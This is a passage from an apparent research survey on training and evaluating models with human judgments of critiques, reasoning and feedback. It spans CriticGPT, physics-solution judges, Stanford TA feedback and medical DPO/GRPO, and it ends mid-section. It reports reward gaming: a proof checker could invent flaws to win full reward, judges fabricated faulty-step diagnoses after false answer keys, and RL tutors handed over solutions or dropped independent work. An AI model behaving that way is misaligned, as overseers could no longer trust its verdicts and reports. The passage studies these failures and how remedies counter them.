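A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the bug that matters, but also more likely to include a nitpick or a bug that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues found this for longer critiques, and found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

To control the balance, they had the critic write 28 candidate critiques per item and chose the one with the highest value of

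$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much an extra comment is worth. Suppose a short critique with two comments scores 2.0 and a longer one with five comments scores 1.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the longer one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. Before this search, RLHF had made the critic cautious, with fewer false claims but also fewer real finds. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than any setting of $\lambda$, because they could delete invented bugs and keep the rest.

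The team didn't know which balance would most help annotators who label training data. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI reviewer that can read a whole codebase and run code, and conclude that the balance depends on the use. When a model checks code during another model's training, they accept false alarms in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. When it reviews code for programmers, false alarms make people stop reading, so accuracy comes first. They want each comment to maximise

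$$P(\text{correct})\times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each $C$ is a benefit or cost. In an invented case, a serious bug would cost 60 minutes later, checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 20. The comment is worth making if it has at least a 31% chance of being right. If the bug would cost only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 83%. A preference label collected without stating the use leaves each annotator to guess at these costs.

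Trębacz and colleagues also report that programmers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a less artificial signal than a rating, since a programmer who acts on a comment has usually thought about the code. But it still depends on how plausible a comment seems as well as whether it is sound, and a programmer might follow a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than disputing it.

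### Planted and natural bugs

The contractors' planted bugs differed from the natural bugs in the evaluation, which an annotator had already caught in ChatGPT's code. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, partly because a bug that every annotator missed could not enter the set. CriticGPT adapted to the planted bugs. Compared with ChatGPT, CriticGPT without the search step did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

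Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, found a gap in the other direction. He tested twelve models on circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. Each of 42 designs had one version with a real bug from a code-writing model and another with a small automatic change, such as a swapped operator. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted one in 9 of 504. He suggests that a swapped operator stands out, while code containing a model's own bug looks right throughout. Planted bugs can therefore be harder or easier to catch than natural ones, depending on who plants them and how. OpenAI's contractors produced difficult bugs because they were working against a critic.

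A planted bug is also rarely the only thing wrong. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tests whether models find security flaws that another model has inserted into code from GitHub. It treats the original code as free of flaws, and acknowledges that a model that finds a real flaw there is penalized for a false alarm. Trębacz and colleagues have the same problem with a test set of issues that people had already confirmed. If the reviewer finds something new when given more time, a person has to check whether it is right.

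In each of these cases, a match with the partial reference is better evidence than a mismatch. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) measured this asymmetry for short factual answers. It checked 624 answers against lists of accepted ones. The check wrongly passed 5 answers and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the lists were incomplete. When contractors label critiques of code, a developer can therefore trust the label "caught the planted bug" more than the label "invented a bug".

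OpenAI found some evidence that CriticGPT can help people notice errors that weren't inserted deliberately. It ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which involved no code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second annotator rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and a convincing critique can lower a rating even if the critique is wrong.

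In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a programming problem was correct, without running the code. The researchers used test suites to determine the right answer. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve the contractors' accuracy. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better training labels and then to better code, but they did not test this. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) comes closer to testing whether critiques improve code. It trained small critics to advise a larger coding model as the model works, first by SFT and then by DPO on pairs that favoured correct and clear guidance. On a benchmark of real software issues, six coding agents solved 5.6% to 16.0% more with the critics' advice. This shows that DPO on critiques can be useful, but Claude Opus 4.6 was both teacher and judge for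 the training data, so it is still unknown whether human preferences would supply equally good pairs.

### A right verdict with an invented reason

A critic can also reach the right verdict about code or a proof and give a false reason for it. To check for this, Mahmud had language models compare each explanation of a bug with the known defect, and had a person check every explanation the models judged false. In 94% of correct "buggy" verdicts, the explanation named the real defect. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74% of buggy designs buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will get many verdicts right for made-up reasons, and across the twelve models, reviewers rejected correct designs 325 times and passed buggy ones 59 times.

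Training on verdicts alone can reward this. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model at the Chinese company DeepSeek to check mathematical proofs. Mathematicians scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model had to list the problems it found and predict the score. Its reward was one minus the gap between its score $s'$ and the mathematicians' score $s$:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

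If a proof deserved a score of 0, the model could invent a flaw, predict 0 and receive the full reward. Comparing the prediction with the known score tested only the verdict, just as comparing a solution with an answer key tests only the final answer.

The remedy was to collect judgments of the explanations themselves. Mathematicians scored the model's analyses one at a time, rather than choosing between pairs, on whether the problems listed existed and justified the verdict. Shao and colleagues trained a second checker on these scores and multiplied its rating into the reward, so an invented flaw could cancel the whole reward for a correct verdict. The average quality rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. The second checker produced these quality ratings, and the model had been trained to get high ratings from it, so a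 rise was likely in any case. Still, the unchanged accuracy fits the view that verdicts and explanations can improve separately.

### When the judge knows the final answer

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how knowing the final answer affects judgments of reasoning in physics. The judges in the main experiment were language models, and physicists helped establish where the errors were.

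The 79 physics questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered all of them in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. Any errors were the models' own. For each solution, the team recorded whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, contained the first false claim.

People found even this difficult. In a pilot with 18 solutions and six annotators, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step containing the error only 43% of the time, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. The 86% may be partly because an annotator who knows the final answer is wrong can infer an error without finding it. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning,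 in which a solver tries an approach and drops it. The team decided to count false claims made during exploration as errors, but not the choice of a bad approach.

For the main set, physicists reviewed 174 solutions and two language models debated all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the final labels, 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning.

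Eight models then looked for the first false step in every solution, without the reference answer and then again with it. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had written a third of the solutions. The second time, the models were told that the answer was known to be correct and warned that a solution can reach it and still contain a false step.

| Solutions | Number | Change in share flagged as containing an error |
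|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | +0.299 |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | 24 | −0.083 |
| Right answer, no error | 130 | about −0.10 |

Knowing the answer helped the judges a lot when the solution's answer was wrong. There was no evidence that it helped them catch flawed reasoning behind a right answer. Their success rate on those solutions fell slightly, but the confidence interval for the change runs from −0.196 to +0.030, so the fall could be chance. The judges also raised fewer false alarms about sound solutions. These two changes nearly cancelled out, so among solutions with the right answer, the judges were barely better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on flawed and sound solutions, rose from 0.586 to 0.597, where 0.5 is chance.

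Across all solutions, however, the judges' average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796 with the key. Yeadon and colleagues show that this gain is a misleading measure of how well the judges check physics. They calculate the score of a rule that compares only the last line with the key and flags any solution whose answer differs. The rule catches all 83 wrong answers, misses all 24 hidden flaws and never flags a sound solution. Its balanced accuracy is 0.888, higher than the judges' average with the key.

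Giving the models the answer key also hid differences in their ability. Without it, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.528, close to chance, while Claude Fable 5 reached 0.844. With it, Qwen3-32B flagged 96% of the solutions with wrong answers and Claude Fable 5 flagged 99%. Finding the exact false step remained hard even with the key, which raised the average success rate only from 0.261 to 0.379.

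The result for hidden flaws is limited by the kind of flaws in the sample as well as by its small size. In 22 of the 24 solutions, the flaw did not undermine the answer, because the model had repaired it, it concerned a side remark, or the result did not depend on it. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the solver had to say whether adding a mute to a violin makes a frequency go up or down. The model based its answer, "down", on a fall in amplitude, and "down" happens to be right for the frequency as well. Explanation B in the boat item also lacks a valid argument for its answer, and two cases are too few to show how often judges would catch such a flaw.

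#### Swapping the answer key

Solutions with wrong answers differ from those with hidden flaws in other ways too, so Yeadon and colleagues also changed the key while keeping the solutions the same. For 82 solutions with a wrong answer, they told seven of the judges that the wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true key and 0.389 lower than with no key, so the false key made the judges accept errors they could find without a key.

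A false answer key even led judges to pass solutions in which they had found the specific error without a key. In 177 cases, a judge without a key had correctly identified the false step. Judges passed only 2 of these solutions as free of errors when given the true key, but 98 when given the false key that matched the solution's answer.

The reverse swap used 50 sound solutions, each paired with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share of solutions the judge flagged rose by 0.580. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the solution, although the team had found no error there. To a developer, these explanations would look like careful diagnoses of a faulty step, but the judge made them only after it received the false key.

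Judges that were better at finding flaws were no less likely to be misled by a false answer key. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of the flawed solutions without a key, but only 27% with a false key that matched the solution's answer. Fable 5 fell from 83% to 19%. As Yeadon and colleagues point out, it isn't irrational to rely on a key that someone has certified as correct, but the verdict then provides little independent evidence about the reasoning. False keys also occur by accident. Of the 99 questions the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

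An earlier study by some of the same physicists found that a false solution also distorts marks. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions that people had already marked. The average of the five models' marks was off by 12.7% of the available marks without a solution, 8.3% with the correct one and 31.6% with a false one. But the models still ranked the answers much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.772 with the false solution and 0.849 without a solution. A false solution might therefore distort comparisons less than marks. However, the ranking compared answers to different questions, so it doesn't show how a false solution would affect a choice between two explanations of the same question.

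OpenAI's contractors knew which bug had been planted, but they still had to read a critique to tell whether it had found that bug. A judge who knows the final answer to a physics question, by contrast, can check the last line and ignore the explanation. Even with a known bug, though, a contractor can skim a critique for the fault they expect and pay little attention to the other comments.

### What human experts might do with an answer key

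Yeadon and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether physicists would respond to a key in the same way. An expert who knows the answer might find an error sooner by working backwards from it, or might check less carefully once the last line matches. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' pilot studies, people found it hard not to mark down an explanation when they disagreed with its answer, so human judgments of reasoning also depend on the conclusion. But those studies used everyday questions, and nobody has repeated the key swap with physicists.

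This effect could also have biased the team's own labels. The people and models who located the errors could see the reference answer, and Yeadon and colleagues warn that this could make subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with right answers. If so, there were more than 24 hidden flaws, and some solutions labeled sound were rightly flagged as flawed.

One safeguard is to collect a judgment before revealing the answer. When the eight judges gave a verdict before seeing the true key, they found the exact false step in 41.8% of flawed solutions, more than in any other condition. But seeing the key also led them to withdraw some correct objections to flawed solutions that had the right answer. A developer who tries this with human annotators should therefore keep both the first and revised judgments. Asking for the flaw before the verdict may also help. Mahmud found that three models reviewed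 circuits 11 to 16 percentage points more accurately when they traced the logic and wrote their reasons first, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs. It is unknown whether writing reasons first would help people as much.

People who know where the errors are can still disagree about which explanation is better. Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004), in *Grading student problem solutions*, asked 30 physics faculty to grade two student solutions to a problem about a stone whirled on a string. Both reached the right answer. One explained its reasoning in detail and contained two mistakes that cancelled out. The other gave a few equations with no explanation, and the student who wrote it could have made the same mistakes. The researchers had already marked the errors. Twelve instructors gave the detailed solution the higher grade, thirteen preferred the one without explanation,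 and five graded them equally.

Teaching assistants favored the bare solution more strongly than faculty did. In Henderson, Marshman and colleagues (2016), *Instructional Goals and Grading Practices of Graduate Students*, 18 assistants graded the same two solutions after a semester of teaching and a training course. They gave the bare solution an average of 8.3 out of 10 and the detailed one 6.6, compared with faculty averages of 8.0 and 7.7. Nearly all the assistants had said that grading should help students learn from their mistakes, which is difficult when a solution doesn't show the student's thinking.

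The interviews with faculty suggest why. The researchers analysed six in detail and concluded that five of these instructors put the burden of proof on themselves, taking off marks only when they could point to a definite mistake. They could find no such mistake in the bare solution, and most of them assumed that the student had reasoned correctly. An annotator with the same habit would favour explanations that make fewer claims, even when the missing steps are the ones that most need checking.

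## Teaching assistants choose feedback while grading

The crowdworkers, lawyers and contractors in the earlier studies judged explanations in order to provide labels. Teaching assistants (TAs) already explain what is right or wrong in students' work as part of their job, and a grading tool can record which explanations they choose to send. *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, 2025) describes such a tool for a Stanford University probability course, and a model trained with DPO on the TAs' decisions. One offering of the course had 330 students and 15 TAs, and the other had 289 students and 13 TAs.

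Each problem comes with a TA's example solution, so graders know the right answer but not which comment will help a particular student understand it.

### How a grading decision becomes preference pairs

For each student answer, the TA sees two suggested comments, one from GPT-4o and one from a smaller model that the team trains on the course. The TA can send either comment unchanged, edit one, or write a new one. The tool has no role in the grade.

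In an invented item, students have to find the probability of getting at least one six in four rolls of a fair die. One student adds 1/6 four times and gets 2/3. The right answer is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 0.52. The TA sees these suggestions:

> **Suggestion 1.** You have the right chance of a six on a single roll. But adding the four chances counts some outcomes more than once, such as a six on both the first and second rolls.
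>
> **Suggestion 2.** This is incorrect. Use the complement rule. The answer is 1 − (5/6)⁴ ≈ 0.52.

| What the TA does | Chosen text | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|
| Sends suggestion 1 unchanged | Suggestion 1 | Suggestion 2 |
| Adds "Try finding the chance of no sixes first" to suggestion 1 | The edited comment | Suggestion 1 in one pair, suggestion 2 in another |
| Writes a new comment | The new comment | Suggestion 1 in one pair, suggestion 2 in another |

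The team first trained the course model, Llama 3.1 8B, by SFT on comments that TAs had written in past years. After the TAs graded each assignment, the team trained the model with DPO on the TAs' decisions and used the new version for the next assignment. Each round of DPO used 1,408 examples on average and took about seven hours on three GPUs. GPT-4o first listed observations about each student's work, and the course model turned these into a comment, so the training mostly teaches the model how to respond to errors and much less how to find them.

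### What the course staff preferred

Ten current or former course staff members compared comments on three problems without knowing which model had written each comment. Each evaluator saw 20 pairs per problem. GPT-4o wrote one comment in every pair, and either the DPO model or the original SFT model wrote the other.

Evaluators preferred the DPO model's comment 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% of the time, and considered neither suitable for students the other 3.0% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is a score gap of about 0.35, half the gap between quality levels in the lawyers' choices. The DPO model's comments scored 3.13 out of 5 for insight, against 2.79 for GPT-4o's and 2.82 for the SFT model's. Ratings of how natural the comments sounded were similar, at 3.62, 3.47 and 3.56 in the same order.

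The comparison with the SFT model is more informative, because the DPO and SFT models both come from the same Llama model. It suggests that training on the TAs' decisions improved the comments. But the DPO model was also trained on comments that TAs wrote on newer assignments, and ordinary SFT on those comments might have produced some of the gain.

Evaluators who preferred the DPO model's comments called them more specific and encouraging, with suggestions students could act on. Those who preferred GPT-4o's comments found them clearer and more concise, and said the DPO model was sometimes wordy or awkward. Some comments may have won because they were longer, as happened with the lawyers.

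The project aims to match the preferences of a specific teaching team, so it makes sense to have the course's own staff judge the comments. Their judgments are weaker evidence that the comments are better in general, because the DPO model, unlike GPT-4o, was trained on this staff's decisions. Some evaluators may have made those decisions themselves. Probability instructors from another university could have judged the comments without sharing this staff's preferences.

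In the course itself, TAs mostly wrote their own comments.

| Round | Course model's comment | GPT-4o's comment | TA's own comment | Course model's share of model comments sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SFT) | 12.5% | 16.3% | 71.2% | 43% |
| 2 (DPO) | 29.7% | 21.1% | 49.2% | 58% |
| 3 (DPO) | 16.3% | 14.8% | 68.9% | 52% |
| 5 (DPO) | 27.5% | 13.8% | 58.7% | 67% |

The table omits round 4, when a formatting bug hid the equations in students' answers from the models and the team had preference data for only two problems.

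Woodrow and colleagues warn against reading the last column as steady progress, though it rises steadily apart from round 3. One TA graded each problem, and each assignment had two to four problems, so at most four people made the decisions in each row, even where there were hundreds. If one of three graders prefers to write every comment, that habit alone accounts for a third of the decisions. The problems also changed with every assignment, so the rise from 43% to 67% could come from a better model, different graders or easier problems.

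The same concern applies to the training data, because each round trains the model on the preferences of two to four people, and the next round's graders may not share them. The experiments with NLI annotators showed that DPO can pick up one person's style of explaining even when no one's explanations are worse than anyone else's.

### What an edited comment teaches the model

An edited or new comment is always the chosen text, and it produces two pairs, while an unchanged suggestion produces one. If every decision entered training, the TAs' own text was the chosen text in at least 66% to 83% of the pairs, depending on the round. Most of the data therefore contrasts human writing with machine writing. The two differ in content, as when a TA corrects a comment based on a misreading of the student's work, but also in length, punctuation, the course's favourite terms and anything else that distinguishes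 TAs from models. Learning these differences is part of the goal for a team that wants comments in its own style, but a developer who wants sounder explanations can't tell how much of the improvement is style.

The rule also assumes that the TA's version is better, and nobody checks whether it is. OpenAI's contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, and TAs may have a similar bias. A TA who rewrites a good suggestion out of habit still creates two pairs that rank the rewrite above machine-written text. Because the human text wins every such comparison, the data put no upper limit on the score gap. If another TA, comparing blind, would prefer the rewritten comment 70% of the time, that would justify a gap of 0.85, but DPO will keep widening the gap for as long as training continues.

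Small edits are probably the most informative decisions. In the die example, the edited comment starts with all of suggestion 1. The model gives those shared words the same probability in both texts, so they cancel out of the DPO margin. The margin then depends only on the choice between adding the hint and stopping, which is what the TA changed. The edited comment and suggestion 2 have no such overlap, and they differ in tone, length and whether they give away the answer.

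A TA who edits suggestion 1 presumably liked it more than suggestion 2, but the pairs don't record that preference because both suggestions become rejected texts. Adding a third pair, with suggestion 1 chosen over suggestion 2, would record it without extra work for the TA.

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) uses edits more locally, training a model to imitate the editor's replacement at the point where the original text went wrong. It describes DPO, with the replacement preferred over the original passage, as an alternative that would also push the model away from the mistake, but it doesn't compare the two methods.

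DPO can widen the margin between the chosen and rejected text without making the chosen text likely, so a course model could learn to avoid its old suggestions without learning to write what the TAs wrote. In machine translation, *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) pairs translators' corrections with the raw output and reports the best results from SFT on the corrections followed by preference training. Woodrow and colleagues used SFT once, on older comments, and DPO in every later round.

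#### Choosing between two models in a hurry

Even when a TA sends a suggestion unchanged, the two comments in the pair come from different models. Woodrow and colleagues included GPT-4o because the staff considered it a strong baseline and it let them roughly compare the models in every round. But a TA who finds GPT-4o's tone harsh may reject its comments regardless of what they explain. Two drafts from the course model would probably have sounded more alike, leaving the TA to choose by content.

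Workload can also affect the choice. A TA with about 300 answers to grade for one problem has good reason to send the first acceptable comment. If both suggestions are acceptable and the TA picks whichever is quicker to check, the labels will be biased towards comments that make few claims. The Stanford TAs didn't accept whatever appeared, since they wrote their own comments about half to 70% of the time, but sending a suggested comment still shows only that the TA found it acceptable.

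Approval was more common in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi with 165 students in five UK secondary schools. Expert tutors supervised LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, and could revise each message it drafted. The registry entry for a follow-up trial, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, reports that tutors approved 76% of the drafts without substantive edits. These approvals provide even less comparative information than the Stanford picks because the tutors had no second draft to compare.

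### Fewer suggestions but a higher score

Woodrow and colleagues also had GPT-4o score comments from 0 to 1 against a rubric from earlier work on mathematics feedback.

| Criterion | DPO model | GPT-4o | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.932 | 0.862 | 0.852 |
| Doesn't reveal the answer | 0.980 | 0.973 | 0.982 |
| Suggests an improvement | 0.163 | 0.229 | 0.321 |
| Positive tone | 0.989 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
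| Overall | 0.724 | 0.664 | 0.682 |

The DPO model's feedback scored highest overall even though it contained the fewest suggestions for improvement, because it scored higher for correctness and tone. A student with a wrong answer might weigh these qualities differently, since a kind and accurate comment is of limited use if it doesn't help the student do better next time.

Some of the difference from teachers may come from which answers the teachers commented on. The rubric was designed for wrong answers, but the course data included right ones, which may need no suggestion. TAs may also have been more likely to write their own comment when a student had made a mistake. The standard errors are consistent with such selection, as they imply roughly half as many teacher comments as comments from either model.

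That explanation works less well for the difference between the two models, which both wrote suggestions for the graders. If the DPO model had just become more like the TAs, it should have made more suggestions than GPT-4o. Perhaps it didn't because a suggestion gives the TA something to disagree with, while praise such as "Nice use of the complement rule" is safe to send. Most of the physics instructors Henderson and colleagues interviewed likewise took off marks only for definite mistakes, which favoured solutions containing few claims. Checking whether the TAs' choices discouraged suggestions would require counting them in the chosen and rejected comments.

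The evaluators in the blind study said almost the opposite, praising the DPO model for suggestions that students could act on. They judged only three problems, and GPT-4o may count suggestions differently from people. GPT-4o was also the judge in a second automated test. It was 8.73 times as likely to rate its own comments unhelpful as the DPO model's, and 7 times as likely to rate them inaccurate, so it was at least not favouring its own.

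### Teacher preference and student learning

Woodrow and colleagues did not measure whether students used the comments or learned from them. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that experts' preferences may be a poor guide to how much students learn. In that study, 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems that AI tutors had written for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Their 2,028 paired reviews clearly separated most of the AI tutors. Students also took a test before and after an hour with one of the AI tutors. Average gains for the 12 AI tutors that taught both sections of the test ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 percentage points, and the differences were well within what chance could produce (p = 0.755).

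This doesn't show that the experts were wrong. They judged the plans, but students also experienced the conversation and the speed of the replies. In quantitative practice, students tended to object less to answers from the tutors the experts preferred. Learning gains are also very noisy. The study's figures imply that students' gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a true difference of 2 points between two tutors would take roughly 1,050 one-hour sessions with each, before adjusting for students' starting scores. A TA's choice takes one click, which explains much of the appeal of preference labels.

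A student's next attempt is much easier to observe than learning. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, studied 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at Berkeley, where an AI tutor commented on each failed attempt. A language model checked the comments against a teaching rubric and compared successive submissions to see which advice students had followed. Students followed more of the advice in comments that met the rubric's criteria, but were not much more likely to apply it correctly.

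Comments that revealed the answer were an exception. When students followed advice from these comments, they applied it correctly 67.8% of the time in one semester and 79.4% in another, compared with 50.9% and 53.0% for comments that withheld the answer. Niousha and colleagues suspect that students were copying the answers. A model trained on students' success at their next attempt could therefore learn to write comments that give away the answer, which teachers would have rejected.

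#### Training with simulated students

Several teams have replaced teacher preference with a prediction of how a student would respond. An early example is *Closing the Loop* (2024), which used simulated revisions of essays to build DPO pairs for writing feedback. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to tutor in mathematics. They scored each candidate message by

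$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)r$$

where $y$ is the predicted chance that the student's next reply is correct, $r$ is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. Two messages formed a preference pair if their scores differed by more than 0.1. In one of their examples, two messages both had the top rating for teaching, but the predicted chances of a correct reply were 0.84 and 0.59. Their scores would be 0.92 and 0.795, so the first would become the chosen text.

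After DPO, the predicted chance of a correct reply averaged 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for human tutors. Teaching ratings stayed close to GPT-4o's. But the same prediction model supplied the training signal and measured the result, and the trained tutor raised the prediction mainly by asking more manageable questions, such as what $50 divided by 2 is. This can be good teaching, but correct replies to easier questions don't show that the student has learned more. Two university students ranked messages by how likely each was to get a correct reply. Their rankings barely agreed with each other (rank correlation 0.06) or with the prediction model's (0.08).

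Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, used a stricter test and reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Their simulated student, an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, attempts a new version of the problem after the conversation and can see only its own messages, not the tutor's. The tutor's reward depends on

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

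when the student improves, where each $p$ is the chance of solving the new problem. A rise from 40% to 70% gives a gain of 0.5. A language model also checks each conversation, and the tutor receives a penalty if it says something false or hands over the solution.

Without that check, a small tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with it, although the student's average gain was nearly the same (0.23 and 0.25). The reward for learning didn't discourage giving away solutions, because the simulated student did about as well either way. The largest tutor also stopped assigning independent work, since any benefit would come after the single conversation that counted toward the reward. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that a language model lacks a human learner's feelings, limited memory and typical misconceptions.

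In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the simulated students more realistic by training them on records of real learners. In chess, their simulators predicted a particular player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 playing the part of that player. They then used a simulator to provide the reward for training a chess tutor. Expert raters found this tutor more accurate and better adapted to the player than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. However, only the players' mistakes in the chess data were real. Language models had written the coaching, and a chess engine had supplied the improved moves, so the data did not show how real players respond to coaching. The final test also relied on expert ratings and did not measure whether chess players improved.

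The LearnLM trial followed real students, and those whose tutors supervised the model were 5.5 percentage points more likely to answer new questions correctly than those with human tutors alone, though the confidence interval includes zero. The tutors' revisions and the students' later answers come from the same sessions, so researchers could check whether the model's drafts that tutors approved were the ones that helped students.

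## Clinicians judge medical reasoning without a settled right answer

The Stanford TAs had an example solution for every problem they graded, but a doctor who reads a model's treatment plan usually has nothing comparable. The closest substitute is often the patient's record, which shows what another doctor decided but rarely why, and doesn't show whether a different decision would have worked as well.

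Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, trained models on 8,201 records from the infertility clinic of a hospital in Chengdu, China. Given a patient's age, weight, hormone levels, ultrasound findings and medical history, a model had to write out its reasoning and then make five decisions:

- the type of infertility
- the initial diagnosis, in its own words
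- a treatment strategy, such as standard in vitro fertilisation (IVF), from a list of 11
- a drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries, from a list of 12
- the starting dose of the stimulating hormone

The team first used SFT to train an 8-billion-parameter medical model to imitate the records. They then tried three ways to improve the SFT model: DPO, treatment guidelines in the prompt, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method.

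### Preference pairs that no expert chose

The training texts had to include reasoning for the recorded decisions, but having doctors write thousands of explanations was too expensive. A language model wrote them instead, guided by six worked examples that two senior doctors had prepared.

The team had tested this method in an earlier study, *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025). They gave DeepSeek-R1 the data and recorded decisions of 200 patients and had it write arguments leading from the data to the decisions. Doctors with more than ten years' experience rated the arguments' clinical accuracy at an average of 4.18 out of 5 when the prompt contained six varied, carefully written examples, 3.91 with five brief examples picked at random, and 3.85 with none.

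In one case, both partners carried a harmful variant of the same gene, so the plan included genetic testing of the embryos. This test requires the clinic to inject a single sperm into each egg, because stray DNA could contaminate the result. With the two weaker prompts, the model wrote that injection was unnecessary because the man's semen was normal. The doctors could tell that the careful examples produced better texts, but GPT-4o, rating the same texts on the same criteria, gave all three sets almost identical scores, between 3.96 and 4.00.

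For DPO, the chosen text was the recorded decisions together with the model-written reasoning, and the rejected text was whatever the SFT model wrote for the same patient. No expert compared the two texts, although Liu and colleagues describe this step as aligning the model with expert preferences. Doctors had supplied the recorded decisions and the worked examples, and each text was labeled chosen or rejected according to its source.

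In 300 of the 1,678 cases the team assembled for this stage, the SFT model already matched the record on both treatment strategy and drug regimen. The team still labeled its text as rejected, so these pairs may have taught the model little more than to prefer another model's wording. The TAs' own comments were also always labeled as preferred over the suggestions, but a TA had at least read each suggestion first.

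### Matching the record

In GRPO, the model writes several outputs for each patient and receives a reward for each one. Training then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely. The reward measured how well an output matched the record:

$$\text{reward} = 0.2\,(\text{type}) + 0.3\,(\text{strategy}) + 0.3\,(\text{regimen}) + 0.2\,(\text{dose})$$

Each of the first three terms is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The dose term is 1 if the dose is within 25 units of the recorded one, 0.5 if it is within 50, and 0 otherwise. An output with the recorded type and strategy, a different regimen, and a dose 40 units off would score 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. Neither the reasoning nor the initial diagnosis affects these four terms.

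| Match with the record | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility | 92.57% | 92.20% | 92.57% |
| Treatment strategy | 73.81% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
| Drug regimen | 63.70% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
| Average of the three | 76.69% | 76.04% | 77.14% |
| At least one recorded diagnosis named | 87.45% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
| Every recorded diagnosis named (exact match) | 16.08% | 4.63% | 20.32% |

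GRPO had the best average accuracy, but it beat SFT by less than half a percentage point. On a test set of about 820 patients, GRPO matched roughly 22 more treatment strategies than SFT and 11 fewer regimens, a net gain of 11 in about 2,460 decisions. The team did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. They also ran the SFT model on test records while gathering material for DPO and GRPO, so the later training may have included some of the test patients.

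DPO barely changed the model's three multiple-choice decisions but made its diagnoses much worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the preference signal is diluted because the two texts in a pair are long and largely identical. This could explain why the model learned little from DPO, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model got worse at diagnosis.

The way the team built the pairs may also have contributed. The SFT model usually named at least one recorded diagnosis, and its outputs were always the rejected texts. Because DPO applies one label to a whole text, it may have made correct diagnoses less likely along with the errors around them. The match rates come from a language model's comparison of the two diagnoses, and they can't separate a wrong diagnosis from a shortened or missing one. GRPO's reward also ignored the diagnosis, yet the diagnosis improved slightly, so leaving it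 out of the training signal is not enough to cause a collapse.

### Why doctors preferred the SFT model

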